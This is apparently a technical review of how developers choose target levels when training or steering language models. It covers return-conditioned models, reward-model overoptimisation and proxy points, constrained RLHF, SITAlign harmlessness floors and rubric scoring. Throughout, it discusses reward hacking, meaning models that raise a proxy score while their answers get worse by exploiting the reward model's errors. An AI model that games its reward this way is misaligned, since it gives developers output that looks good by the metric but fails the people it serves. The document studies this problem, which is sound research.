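In a literature-search version of one of their examples, half of the past searchers used a method that always finds nine trials, and the other half used one that finds ten trials one time in ten and otherwise none. The doctor asks for ten. Every recording that ended with ten used the second method, so the model uses it every time and finds one trial on average, whereas it would have found nine if she had asked for nine.

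Choosing a better target doesn't always help. Suppose the only outcomes to request are success and failure. In the recordings, 10% use a method that succeeds 90% of the time, and 90% use a method that succeeds 10% of the time. Successes with each method then make up 9% of all recordings, so a model asked for success picks each method half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, instead of the 90% it would reach by always using the first method.

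*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes the same problem in the game Connect Four. The agent can play properly and be certain to win, or stack four pieces in the last column and hope that its opponent forgets to block them. Games won either way get the same label, "win".

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return comes close to the request under three conditions:

- The requested return is common enough in the data, with a probability of at least α from every starting state.
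- Actions have nearly certain results, with a probability of at most ε that anything unusual happens.
- The label falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in a decision transformer.

For a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is then at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H<sup>2</sup>.

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a maximum return of 10. If only 1% of the recordings have the requested return (α = 0.01), the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

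This theorem assumes unlimited data, and the amount needed can be enormous even when results are perfectly predictable. In another of their examples, the model favors the better first action only if the user requests a return that appears in fewer than one in 10<sup>H/2</sup> recordings. With twenty steps, that is one in ten billion. SatisfIA's algorithms plan backwards from the end, so they need data only on the individual steps. A model conditioned on returns needs whole recordings that ended at the requested level, and in general it can't combine a good first half of one recording with a good second half of another.

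For language models, the condition about certainty probably holds for writing and fails for research. Adding a word to a text has only one result, and the SteerLM predictor always gives its most likely rating, so the same answer always gets the same label. In research, a database search can return ten trials or none for reasons the agent can't see. Human ratings also involve luck, since a lenient rater may give a mediocre answer a 9.

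### Missing the rating, or getting a misleading one

Suppose the doctor requests a quality of 8, the labeller gives the finished review a 7, and a panel of geriatricians gives it a 5 on the same scale. The total shortfall of 3 consists of two errors:

8 − 5 = (8 − 7) + (7 − 5).

The model missed the requested rating by 1, and the labeller overrated the review by 2. The developer can detect the first error without experts by running the labeller on the finished review, and can reduce it by generating more reviews or training the model further. The second error may come from a bias, such as rating confident prose too highly, and finding it requires a reference judgement.

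Most of the evidence on requested levels concerns only the first error, because it comes from games and simulated robots, which have a built-in score that no labeller can misjudge. SteerLM's toxicity test mixes the two errors. Dong and colleagues requested toxicity levels of 0, 3, 6 and 9 on 100 provocative prompts and measured the answers with Perspective, a separate toxicity classifier with a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. They rise in the right order, but the highest is only about 0.04 above the lowest. The model may have written answers much milder than a 9, or the predictor may give a 9 to answers that get low scores from Perspective. Running the predictor on the same answers would help separate these explanations.

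Conditioning on a rating may exploit the labeller's mistakes less than maximising the rating does. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method needs fewer safeguards than value-based ones because it never optimises a learned function, and optimising one tends to magnify its errors. The advantage probably shrinks at high scores, because the labeller will have overrated a larger share of the few training answers with a 9. Generating new answers and training again on the high-scoring ones, as Yang, Pan and colleagues do, brings back some of the optimisation pressure that conditioning avoids.

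## Training a model up to the point where the reward stops being informative

Most developers train a model to raise a reward model's score rather than ask it for a stated score, so they have to decide when to stop training. They can stop at the proxy point, the score beyond which higher scores no longer correspond to better work. Developers can measure that point, so it is less of a guess than the doctor's 8 out of 10.

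### The peak behind a rising score

The idea rests on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the results to use as proxies.

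They then pushed language models towards high proxy scores with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both methods led to overoptimisation, in which the gold score rose with the proxy score for a while, then fell as the proxy score kept rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far each model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. For a starting model π<sub>0</sub> and a trained model π, it is

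KL = the average of ln[π(y | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y | x)] over the answers y that π writes to prompts x.

It is 0 if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers that it would rarely have written before. With d = √KL, the gain in the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning.

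Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25. Keeping the best of n answers gives a KL of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the developer should keep the best of about 1,400. Keeping the best of 10,000 would produce slightly worse answers.

The usual safeguard is to subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence from the starting model. In these experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

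Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the peak to strong optimisation pushing a language model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. Superficial features dominate the scores of those answers.

### Two rewards with one joint peak

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, turned the peak into a training target. They worked with GPT-2, already an old and small model, which read a snippet of everyday conversation and wrote the next reply. Two rewards compared this reply with the one in the original transcript:

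- METEOR measures the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing.
- The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

Neither is a reward model trained on human preferences, but both serve as proxies in the same way.

The reference judgement was the average of six formulas, three for overlap with the original reply and three for the variety and length of the output. The formulas were chosen to make the average fall when either reward went too high, not to model human preferences. The experiment therefore can't show that such peaks are common, but it does test what a developer can do when one occurs.

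Across ten runs, models were trained on one of two rewards at a time, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reference score rose and then fell for both rewards. But the reward values at the two peaks are not the best pair of targets, because training on one reward also changes the other.

Suppose the doctor's developer has one reward for thoroughness, a, and one for clarity, b, and that the experts' mark is

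10 − (a − 5)<sup>2</sup> − (b − 5)<sup>2</sup>.

The mark is highest, at 10, when thoroughness (a) and clarity (b) are both 5. Suppose training on thoroughness alone raises clarity half as fast, so that b = a/2 throughout the run. The mark then peaks at a = 6, because raising thoroughness slightly past 5 loses less than it gains by bringing clarity closer to 5. If the same holds for training on clarity alone, using the two separate peaks as targets gives (6, 6), which earns a mark of only 8.

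Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the reference scores from all ten runs, as a function of both rewards, and took its highest point. None of the runs had reached that point. They masked regions of the surface with too little data to trust, using a method they call purely heuristic. The targets in their main experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which means the model should match the original speaker's intent in about half of its replies.

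### Multipliers as changing weights

A developer who adds two rewards together has to fix their weights in advance. Moskovitz and colleagues instead let the weights change during training. Let v<sub>i</sub> be the model's average score on reward i, and θ<sub>i</sub> the proxy point for that reward. Their most successful version solves this problem:

minimise the KL from the starting model, subject to v<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub> for every i.

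Many models could hit both targets, and this rule picks the one that has changed least. Similarly, when several actions would meet its target, a SatisfIA agent may prefer those close to a default policy.

To solve the problem, they give each reward a weight μ<sub>i</sub>, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and train the model to maximise

−KL + Σ<sub>i</sub> μ<sub>i</sub> (v<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>).

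After each update of the model, they also update the weights:

μ<sub>i</sub> ← μ<sub>i</sub> + η (θ<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>), where η is a small step size.

If METEOR is at 0.18 and its target is 0.23, its weight rises by 0.05η, and training pushes the score up more strongly. If METEOR reaches 0.25, the weight falls by 0.02η. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the score back down. Moskovitz and colleagues squash the weights into the range from −1 to 1 to keep training stable.

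They compared five methods, all built on PPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning.

| Method | What training aims for | Form of target |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards, with a limit on KL | None |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted squared distance from the proxy points | Point targets |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL | Floors at the proxy points |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | Caps at the proxy points |
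| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL | Point targets at the proxy points |

μ-PPO comes closest to simply ending the reward once the model reaches the level. It stops giving weight to a reward whose floor the model has met, but does not push the score back, so the score can continue to rise if training on the other reward drags it up.

PPO-SAT's formula has a flaw if a developer applies it to each reply, although it looks like the most direct way to train towards a target. A single reply's intent score can only be 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, the squared distance is 0.27 for a match and 0.23 for a miss, so the model would do best by never matching. Constraints on the average v<sub>i</sub> avoid this.

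### Results of the dialogue experiments

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO got the best reference scores, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. To make the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues also allowed ten preliminary runs for choosing the fixed weights in PPO and PPO-SAT. The differences were modest: the scores they plot for all five methods lie between roughly 0.58 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The constraints worked as intended. ξ-PPO approximately hit its targets, All-PPO stayed below its caps, and μ-PPO met its floors but overshot on intent, which may explain why it performed worse than ξ-PPO. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO, whose fixed weights suited only the original length of training.

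They then tested the choice of level more directly by moving the targets. With both targets 10% lower, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower reference score. With both 10% higher, it optimized the rewards at the expense of the KL and also did worse. The joint proxy points did better than the pair of separate ones.

The replies were still not good. When a speaker said that New York University had turned him down, the ξ-PPO model replied, "What did you do?" At a proxy point, increasing the reward further no longer improves the model, but even the best replies that training on that reward can produce may be poor.

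### Looking for the level during one run

Ten runs just to choose two numbers would be expensive with a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried a search that finds the targets while training a single model. It uses the Nelder–Mead method, which improves a small set of guesses without needing any slopes. With two rewards, it keeps three pairs of targets:

1. It trains the model towards each pair with ξ-PPO and records the reference score.
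2. It reflects the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two. For example, if the worst pair is (0.18, 0.44) and the others are (0.20, 0.46) and (0.22, 0.44), the midpoint is (0.21, 0.45) and the new pair is (0.24, 0.46).
3. It trains towards the new pair and records its score. Depending on the result, it keeps the pair, tries one further out or closer in, or shrinks the whole triangle towards the best pair.

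Each pair gets at most an eighth of the training steps, because otherwise most of the run would go toward training on impossible combinations. The search starts near the untrained model's scores for the same reason.

The search reached strong reference scores in one run of 256,000 steps, whereas ten preliminary runs and a final one, at 128,000 steps each, take about 1.4 million steps. One of the searches that Moskovitz and colleagues show stopped at a local peak instead of the highest one. They also warn that few pairs of targets were attainable in this task, so the initial triangle may already have included a decent pair.

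### A learned reward model and a single level

The dialogue experiments used simple formulas as rewards. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ξ-PPO with their own method in a setting closer to ordinary practice. They trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 human-style preference comparisons, used it to relabel 30,000 examples, and trained proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. The language model was Alpaca-7B.

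Dai and colleagues located the proxy point several times by training without a KL penalty until the gold score began to fall, and chose the most conservative result. The constraint then held the proxy score near this level, but the gold score kept changing. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins.

This is a serious problem for any target stated as a score. Two models can have the same average score but differ in quality, because training can keep replacing good answers with ones that exploit the reward model while the average stays the same. Minimising the KL divergence discourages this but does not rule it out. Answer lengths in these runs also varied unpredictably, which is consistent with the model still changing while its score stayed constant.

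Dai and colleagues' own remedy depends on whether the text is familiar from the reward model's training data, not on how high the score is. They also train the reward model to predict the next token in that data. If the language model picks a token to which the reward model gives a probability below 0.0001, training assigns that choice a very low value. In three ordinary PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving only familiar tokens, but on 58% to 62% of those involving unfamiliar ones.

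Dai and colleagues' method reached the highest gold score with all three proxies. The alternatives were plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, ξ-PPO and two ways of combining four reward models, one of which uses the lowest of the four scores. Most of these still overoptimised. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2024) had been more optimistic about combining reward models. They found that adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. Dai and colleagues argue that several reward models can share the same errors on unfamiliar answers.

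The test was not entirely fair to ξ-PPO. Dai and colleagues implemented it themselves, changed how it limits the weights, and used only one reward, so the method could not benefit from balancing several. But using a single reward model is common, and in this test the constraint did not produce the quality its target was supposed to represent.

### Why the weights oscillate

Changing the weights during training can also make scores oscillate around their targets. A score's weight keeps rising while the score is below its target, so the weight is at its highest when the score reaches the target, and the score overshoots. The weight then falls, the score drops below the target, and the cycle repeats. Moskovitz and colleagues blame this oscillation for All-PPO's weaker results. They found it worst for targets in the middle of a reward's range, where an aspiration level will often lie.

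Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show how it happens in a very simple case. Let e be the distance of the score from its target and m the distance of the weight from its final value. If each step changes them to

e + a·m and m − a·e,

the combined distance √(e<sup>2</sup> + m<sup>2</sup>) grows by a factor of √(1 + a<sup>2</sup>). With a = 0.1 that is only 0.5% per step, but after 500 steps the pair is twelve times as far from the solution as when it started.

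Standard methods guarantee at best that the average over all training steps approaches the solution, so the guarantee doesn't cover a developer who deploys the last model. Li and colleagues use an algorithm that estimates at each step where the model and the weights are heading, then uses the estimate to correct the actual update. They prove that the last model converges to the solution if training can choose any probabilities for the possible answers. A neural network can't represent every choice, so for that case they prove that the last model ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on the estimation and approximation errors.

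Their thresholds are minimum levels for secondary qualities such as harmlessness, while training maximises a different reward. The result helps a developer meet a threshold but doesn't show how to set one.

### A principled level that needs the missing judgement

The proxy point is the clearest rule so far for choosing a level. It is based on a measured relationship between the proxy and a better metric, and it gives a reason to stop at that level, because further reward makes the work worse. The experiment with targets 10% too high and 10% too low also shows that the choice matters in practice.

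But finding that point requires the reference judgement, and the developer uses a proxy because that judgement is too expensive. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to it, and in the conference version of *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024) they suggest pausing training now and then to ask people or another AI model for a judgement.

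The circularity is tolerable because a developer needs far fewer reference judgements to find a level than to train on them directly. Suppose a panel of geriatricians reads 30 reviews each time the developer checks the model. Ten runs with 20 checks each would require 6,000 readings. The search within one run, with eight pairs of targets, would require 240. A company that produces reviews in bulk could afford that. Using the experts' marks to set only two numbers also limits how far training can exploit the experts' mistakes.

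A developer with a single reward could use the same readings more simply, by saving the model at every check and keeping the version the experts liked best. Proxy points are more useful when there are several rewards, because each may peak at a different time, so that no single stopping point suits them all. They would also be more useful if a point found for one model could be reused for later ones.

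There is little reason to expect the point to stay the same from one model to the next. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the curves changed with the size of the reward model, the amount of data used to train it and the method of optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues found different points when they considered rewards jointly than when they considered them separately, so adding a second reward can move the point. Dai and colleagues got several estimates for the same reward model and had to choose among them. A company that switches to a new language model should therefore expect to measure the point again.

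The doctor also can't use the rule alone to find out what is good enough, because the proxy point is the level that maximises the reference judgement. A developer can use it to rule out targets that are too high, but a review at half that level might already serve the doctor's purpose, or a review at the proxy point might still be useless. Someone has to look at the reference marks to find out. The proxy point also applies to the average over many outputs, so she can't learn much from it about her one review.

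### When a cap helps

Whether a proxy needs a cap depends on its errors. In the earlier example of a judge with normal, independent errors, expected quality rises by half a point for each point of score, however high the score. So there is no proxy point, and a cap only throws away good drafts.

Now suppose a reward model with no upper limit on its scores behaves this way on 99% of drafts. On the other 1%, its scores are unrelated to quality, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5.

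| Score | Expected quality with ordinary errors only | Expected quality with 1% unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 12 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 14 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

The unrelated scores account for less than 1% of drafts scoring 8 but 92% of those scoring 12, because ordinary drafts almost never score that high. Expected quality peaks at a score just above 10, so a cap there would be useful. But without reference judgements on high-scoring drafts, the developer can't tell which column applies.

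*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this contrast for models trained with a KL penalty. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With such errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its answers are no better than before. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the answers.

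The KL needed to raise the average error depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 requires a KL of at least 10<sup>2</sup>/2 = 50. If instead the error exceeds t with probability 1/t<sup>2</sup>, for any t above 1, the model can raise the average by about 10 by giving answers with errors above 10,000 one time in 2,000. This requires a KL of only about 0.005, because nearly all its answers stay the same.

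Capping the reward for each answer limits how much a few extreme rewards can raise the average. For example, the developer might count any reward above 10 as 10. Capping only the average reward is weaker protection, because the model can stay under that cap with a few vastly overrated answers and many ordinary ones.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and their results were consistent with light tails. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold scores peaked and then fell, probably because the reward model's errors were not independent of the answers. A model in training can learn which features the reward model overrates and produce more of them.

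A cap helps more against such learned errors when they matter mainly at high scores, because the model reaches the cap before exploiting them would raise its reward much. It does little to prevent the model from exploiting errors that raise the reward at any score, like the planted bonus for self-praise.

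## Minimum levels for secondary criteria during generation: SITAlign

SITAlign (Satisficing Inference-Time Alignment) applies targets while the model generates text, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) divides the criteria into a primary one, which the method maximises, and secondary ones, which only have to reach a minimum level. The doctor's developer might maximise a reward for thoroughness and set a minimum for faithfulness to the trials.

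### What happens at each token

Before each token, SITAlign looks for the probabilities of the possible next tokens z that

maximise E[Q<sub>1</sub>(z)] − β · KL, subject to E[Q<sub>i</sub>(z)] ≥ b<sub>i</sub> for every secondary reward i.

Here Q<sub>i</sub>(z) is the expected final score on reward i if the model writes z next, and b<sub>i</sub> is the floor. E is the average over the possible tokens, and β sets the size of the KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The method then works as follows:

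1. It picks ten candidates for the next token from those the model finds most likely.
2. For each candidate, a language model writes the rest of the answer, and the reward models score the result. This gives an estimate of every Q<sub>i</sub>(z).
3. It computes an approximate Lagrange multiplier λ<sub>i</sub>, the weight on reward i, for each floor.
4. It multiplies each candidate's original probability by exp[(Q<sub>1</sub>(z) + Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(z)) / β], rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token.

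Step 2 replaces the world model that SatisfIA's algorithms need, but it takes a lot of compute. With one full continuation per candidate, a 500-token answer requires 5,000 continuations, or about 1.25 million tokens.

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, which the model would write with probabilities of 75% and 25%. Both lead to equally helpful answers, but the expected harmlessness score is −16 after the first and −8 after the second. The average is −14, which is below the floor of −12. With β = 1, a multiplier of 0.137 triples the odds of the second token, so the model picks each token half the time and the average rises to −12.

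Finding the exact multiplier takes repeated calculation, which is too slow to do at every token. Chehade and colleagues therefore use a formula based on a quadratic approximation around zero. For a single floor by itself, with β = 1, it reduces to

λ ≈ (floor − current average) / (average squared score).

In the example, this gives 2/208 ≈ 0.01, which raises the average only from −14 to −13.9. If every score and the floor were 14 points higher, the same formula would give 0.17, and the average would rise above the floor. This shift doesn't change how the answers compare with each other, so it shouldn't affect the result. Chehade and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from their approximation, but they don't report how accurate the multipliers were in practice.

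### How −12 became the floor

To see whether a floor makes sense, Chehade and colleagues took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, and had the model Zephyr-7B write 20 answers to each. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness, from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bins and had GPT-4 decide which answers in each bin were harmless. The share of harmless answers rose with the score and was over 90% above −12. They concluded that an answer only has to score above −12, and used that as the floor for harmlessness.

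This gives the number an observable meaning, which the doctor's 8 out of 10 lacked. But the experiment only converts an acceptable failure rate into a score. Someone still has to choose that rate, and Chehade and colleagues don't explain why 90% is enough and 99% is unnecessary.

The estimate may also be imprecise. Each bin held the same number of answers. If that number was 20, the two bins above −12 contained 40 answers, and finding 36 of them harmless would be compatible with a true share of about 77% to 96%.

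A second problem is that the 90% figure covers all answers scoring above −12, while SITAlign tends to produce answers near −12 whenever more helpfulness means less harmlessness. Suppose 84% of the answers between −12 and −6 are harmless, as are 98% of those between −6 and 0. If the two ranges contain equal numbers of answers, 91% are harmless overall, but a method that stays close to −12 would produce harmless answers only about 84% of the time, or less.

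### Results on three tasks

Chehade and colleagues tested SITAlign on three tasks, using models with 7 billion parameters that are now old.

| Dataset | Model | Maximised | Subject to a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

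GPT-4 scored each method's answer and the baseline model's answer to the same prompt from 1 to 10 on one criterion. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the method's answer scored at least as high as the baseline's. The comparison included methods that follow a single reward, as well as MOD, from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), which maximises a weighted combination of rewards.

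SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness exceeded MOD's by a margin of 22.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the margin was about 10% on the task with a floor for humour. MOD did better on the secondary criteria, so part of SITAlign's lead probably comes from giving up more harmlessness or humour. A stricter test would be to adjust MOD's weights until it matched SITAlign on harmlessness, then compare helpfulness. Chehade and colleagues varied SITAlign's floor but report no such adjustment for MOD.

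They standardised the floors at a 50% win-tie rate on the secondary criterion, equivalent to scores of −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour. They report that SITAlign kept to this rate on all three tasks, but they don't report how many individual answers scored above the floor. A 50% win-tie rate is also lenient, since it means GPT-4 found SITAlign's answer worse on that criterion than the baseline's for half of the prompts. A copy of the baseline's answers should tie every time and reach 100%.

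Raising the threshold made the answers less helpful. The win-tie rate on the secondary criterion rose slightly and then levelled off, which Chehade and colleagues take as evidence that a threshold is sufficient. The levelling off might equally reflect a limit of the method, which uses ten candidates per token and an approximate multiplier and so may be unable to meet a stricter threshold even where safer answers exist.

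### Is a threshold easy to choose?

According to *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, choosing a threshold for a given reward model is "not particularly challenging in practice". A developer can estimate it from GPT-4's verdicts and refine it with any available human feedback. This is quick, but the threshold reflects GPT-4's mistakes, and using GPT-4 again to evaluate the answers cannot reveal them. Suppose 20% of the answers scoring above −12 are harmful and GPT-4 labels half of those harmless. Its verdicts then put the harmless share at 90% instead of 80%, both when the developer sets the threshold and when the developer checks the results.

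A GPT judge may also have trouble rating the two criteria separately. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for two reward models that each scored one criterion. GPT-4 must have distinguished the criteria to some extent in the SITAlign experiments, because it rated MOD higher on one and lower on the other.

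Applying one floor to every prompt is harder to justify. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every answer about cooking and none to answers about medicines would leave those comparisons unchanged, but it would make a floor of −12 easier to meet for cooking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore treats such scores as meaningful only within one prompt, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends converting them into calibrated probabilities before using them for safety decisions. The 90% in the Zephyr experiment is an average over prompts, so the share of harmless answers on a particular topic could be much lower.

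The level also depends on the model that writes the answers. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, is the closest successor to SITAlign so far, though they don't compare the two. It maximises helpfulness while keeping the average of a harm score below a cap. A single multiplier serves all prompts, and the developer finds it in advance from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They set the cap at −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, because the Llama model's answers already had low harm scores. They then tried other caps for the Llama model, choosing the best of 20 answers each time:

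| Cap on average harm | Multiplier | Average harm achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Unattainable |

A cap of −3 has no effect, and at a cap of −4.5 a point of harm counts seventeen times as much as a point of helpfulness. Only caps in a range about one point wide produce a real compromise, and the developer has to measure the model to find that range. The measurements show what the model can achieve but don't establish how much harm is acceptable.

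Human labels would make the choice of floor sounder. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes using human-labelled examples to choose a judge's confidence threshold so that, with a stated probability, the error rate above it stays within a limit. Setting the harmlessness floor in a similar way would require many labels if the limit were strict. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers above the floor are harmful, people would have to check 299 of them and find none harmful. Nobody seems to have published a test of SITAlign's floors with human raters.

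The limit should be stricter for uses where failures do more harm. It matters little if one joke in ten isn't funny, but if one answer in ten about medicines is dangerous, a service that gives 10,000 such answers a day produces 1,000 dangerous ones. The rate for ordinary questions is probably lower than in the experiment, since the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts include questions such as how to dispose of a body, but the doctor would still want to know the rate for questions like hers.

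### An average above the floor

SITAlign's floor applies to an expected score, like the targets in SatisfIA's algorithms. In the example with two tokens, the average is exactly −12, but half the time the model picks the token that leads to an expected score of −16. The method chooses again at the next token and may still meet the floor, unless every continuation from there scores below −12.

LARA's guarantee is even weaker here because it applies to an average over all prompts, so very safe answers to easy questions can offset harmful answers to hard ones. For methods that steer token by token, Chittepu and colleagues describe their multiplier as a heuristic that lacks even that guarantee. An exact rule for the next token would have to account for every possible continuation.

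Other methods target individual answers. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, track how much of the safety limit an answer has used up as it is generated, and prove under their assumptions that the finished answer is safe with a probability approaching one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) generates ten candidates and chooses among them with a penalty for unsafe ones. Over 90% of the resulting answers were safe, compared with 60% for an earlier method that constrains the average during training. Either method can still let through a harmful answer if its safety model scores that answer as safe.

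### How far this is satisficing

Chehade and colleagues describe satisficing as maximising the main goal while the others meet a threshold. In Simon's account, the chooser sets a threshold for the main goal too. SITAlign sets no such threshold for helpfulness, so it can still exploit errors in the helpfulness reward, limited only by the KL penalty and the thresholds on the other criteria. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether their approach reduces overoptimisation.

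A developer could follow Simon more closely by having the model write complete answers and accepting the first one that meets a minimum score on every reward, including helpfulness. Suppose 40% of drafts meet the harmlessness minimum, 30% meet the helpfulness minimum, and the two are independent. Then 12% of drafts meet both, and the model needs about eight attempts on average. For 500-token answers, it would generate roughly 4,200 tokens, compared with SITAlign's 1.25 million. Accepted answers meet the minimums, at least according to the reward models, and the method doesn't select for higher scores. The accepted answers also stay fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.1.

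This method fails when acceptable drafts are very rare. At these lengths, SITAlign needs less computation once fewer than about one draft in 2,500 would pass, provided that its steering works. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) offers a compromise that accepts or rejects short segments, so a bad opening doesn't waste a whole draft. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) explains that Cascade Reward Sampling's threshold starts between a base reward for the prompt and the final target, then changes as the text grows.

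The level can also come from the cost of searching. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each draft as a box with an unknown reward and a cost to open. The method learns from the drafts so far when another is no longer worth its cost, much as Simon's perfectly rational house-seller would. It performed as well as choosing the best of a fixed number of drafts, while generating 15% to 35% fewer. It also rescales the rewards for each prompt, which avoids the problem of using a single floor for every question. But the level depends on the cost of another draft, so cheaper computing would raise the standard for the doctor's review even if her needs stayed the same.

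## Rubric scores under training pressure

A reward model gives a score without reasons, so nobody can tell which qualities a review needs to score at least −12. A rubric splits the score into criteria that the doctor can read and correct before the agent starts. A target of 0.8 then means that a review must meet criteria making up 80% of the total weight. But some models trained to raise rubric scores have raised them while their answers got worse.

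### From a checklist to a total

Each criterion i has a weight w<sub>i</sub>, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. A verifier decides whether the criterion describes the answer (g<sub>i</sub> = 1) or not (g<sub>i</sub> = 0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, turn these verdicts into a score between 0 and 1:

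R = [Σ<sub>w<sub>i</sub> > 0</sub> w<sub>i</sub> g<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>w<sub>i</sub> < 0</sub> |w<sub>i</sub>| (1 − g<sub>i</sub>)] / Σ<sub>i</sub> |w<sub>i</sub>|.

An answer earns a criterion's weight by doing what the criterion requires or avoiding what it prohibits. Suppose the doctor's rubric has five criteria, and stopping the drug suddenly can cause seizures.

| Criterion | Weight | Review A | Review B |
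|---|---|---|---|
| States how much the drug raises the risk of falls | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Reports the trials that found no effect | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against stopping the drug suddenly | 2 | Yes | No |
| Names the databases searched | 2 | No | Yes |
| Makes a claim that its sources contradict | −1 | No | No |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both reviews meet a target of 0.8. Review A doesn't name its databases, which is a nuisance, but review B could lead the doctor to harm a patient.

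The level also depends on the formula. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts the weight of each violation and divides by the positive weights only. With this formula, both reviews would score 7/9 ≈ 0.78 and miss the target. The difference was much larger when Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same model's HealthBench answers both ways. The average was 0.21 with HealthBench's formula and 0.47 with their own, which gives credit for every fault the answer avoids.

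Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge giving graded scores may separate good from bad answers more widely on one criterion than on another. If good and bad answers get 0.9 and 0.1 on the first criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on the second, meeting the first raises the total score four times as much as meeting the second.

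### Making up for a missing warning

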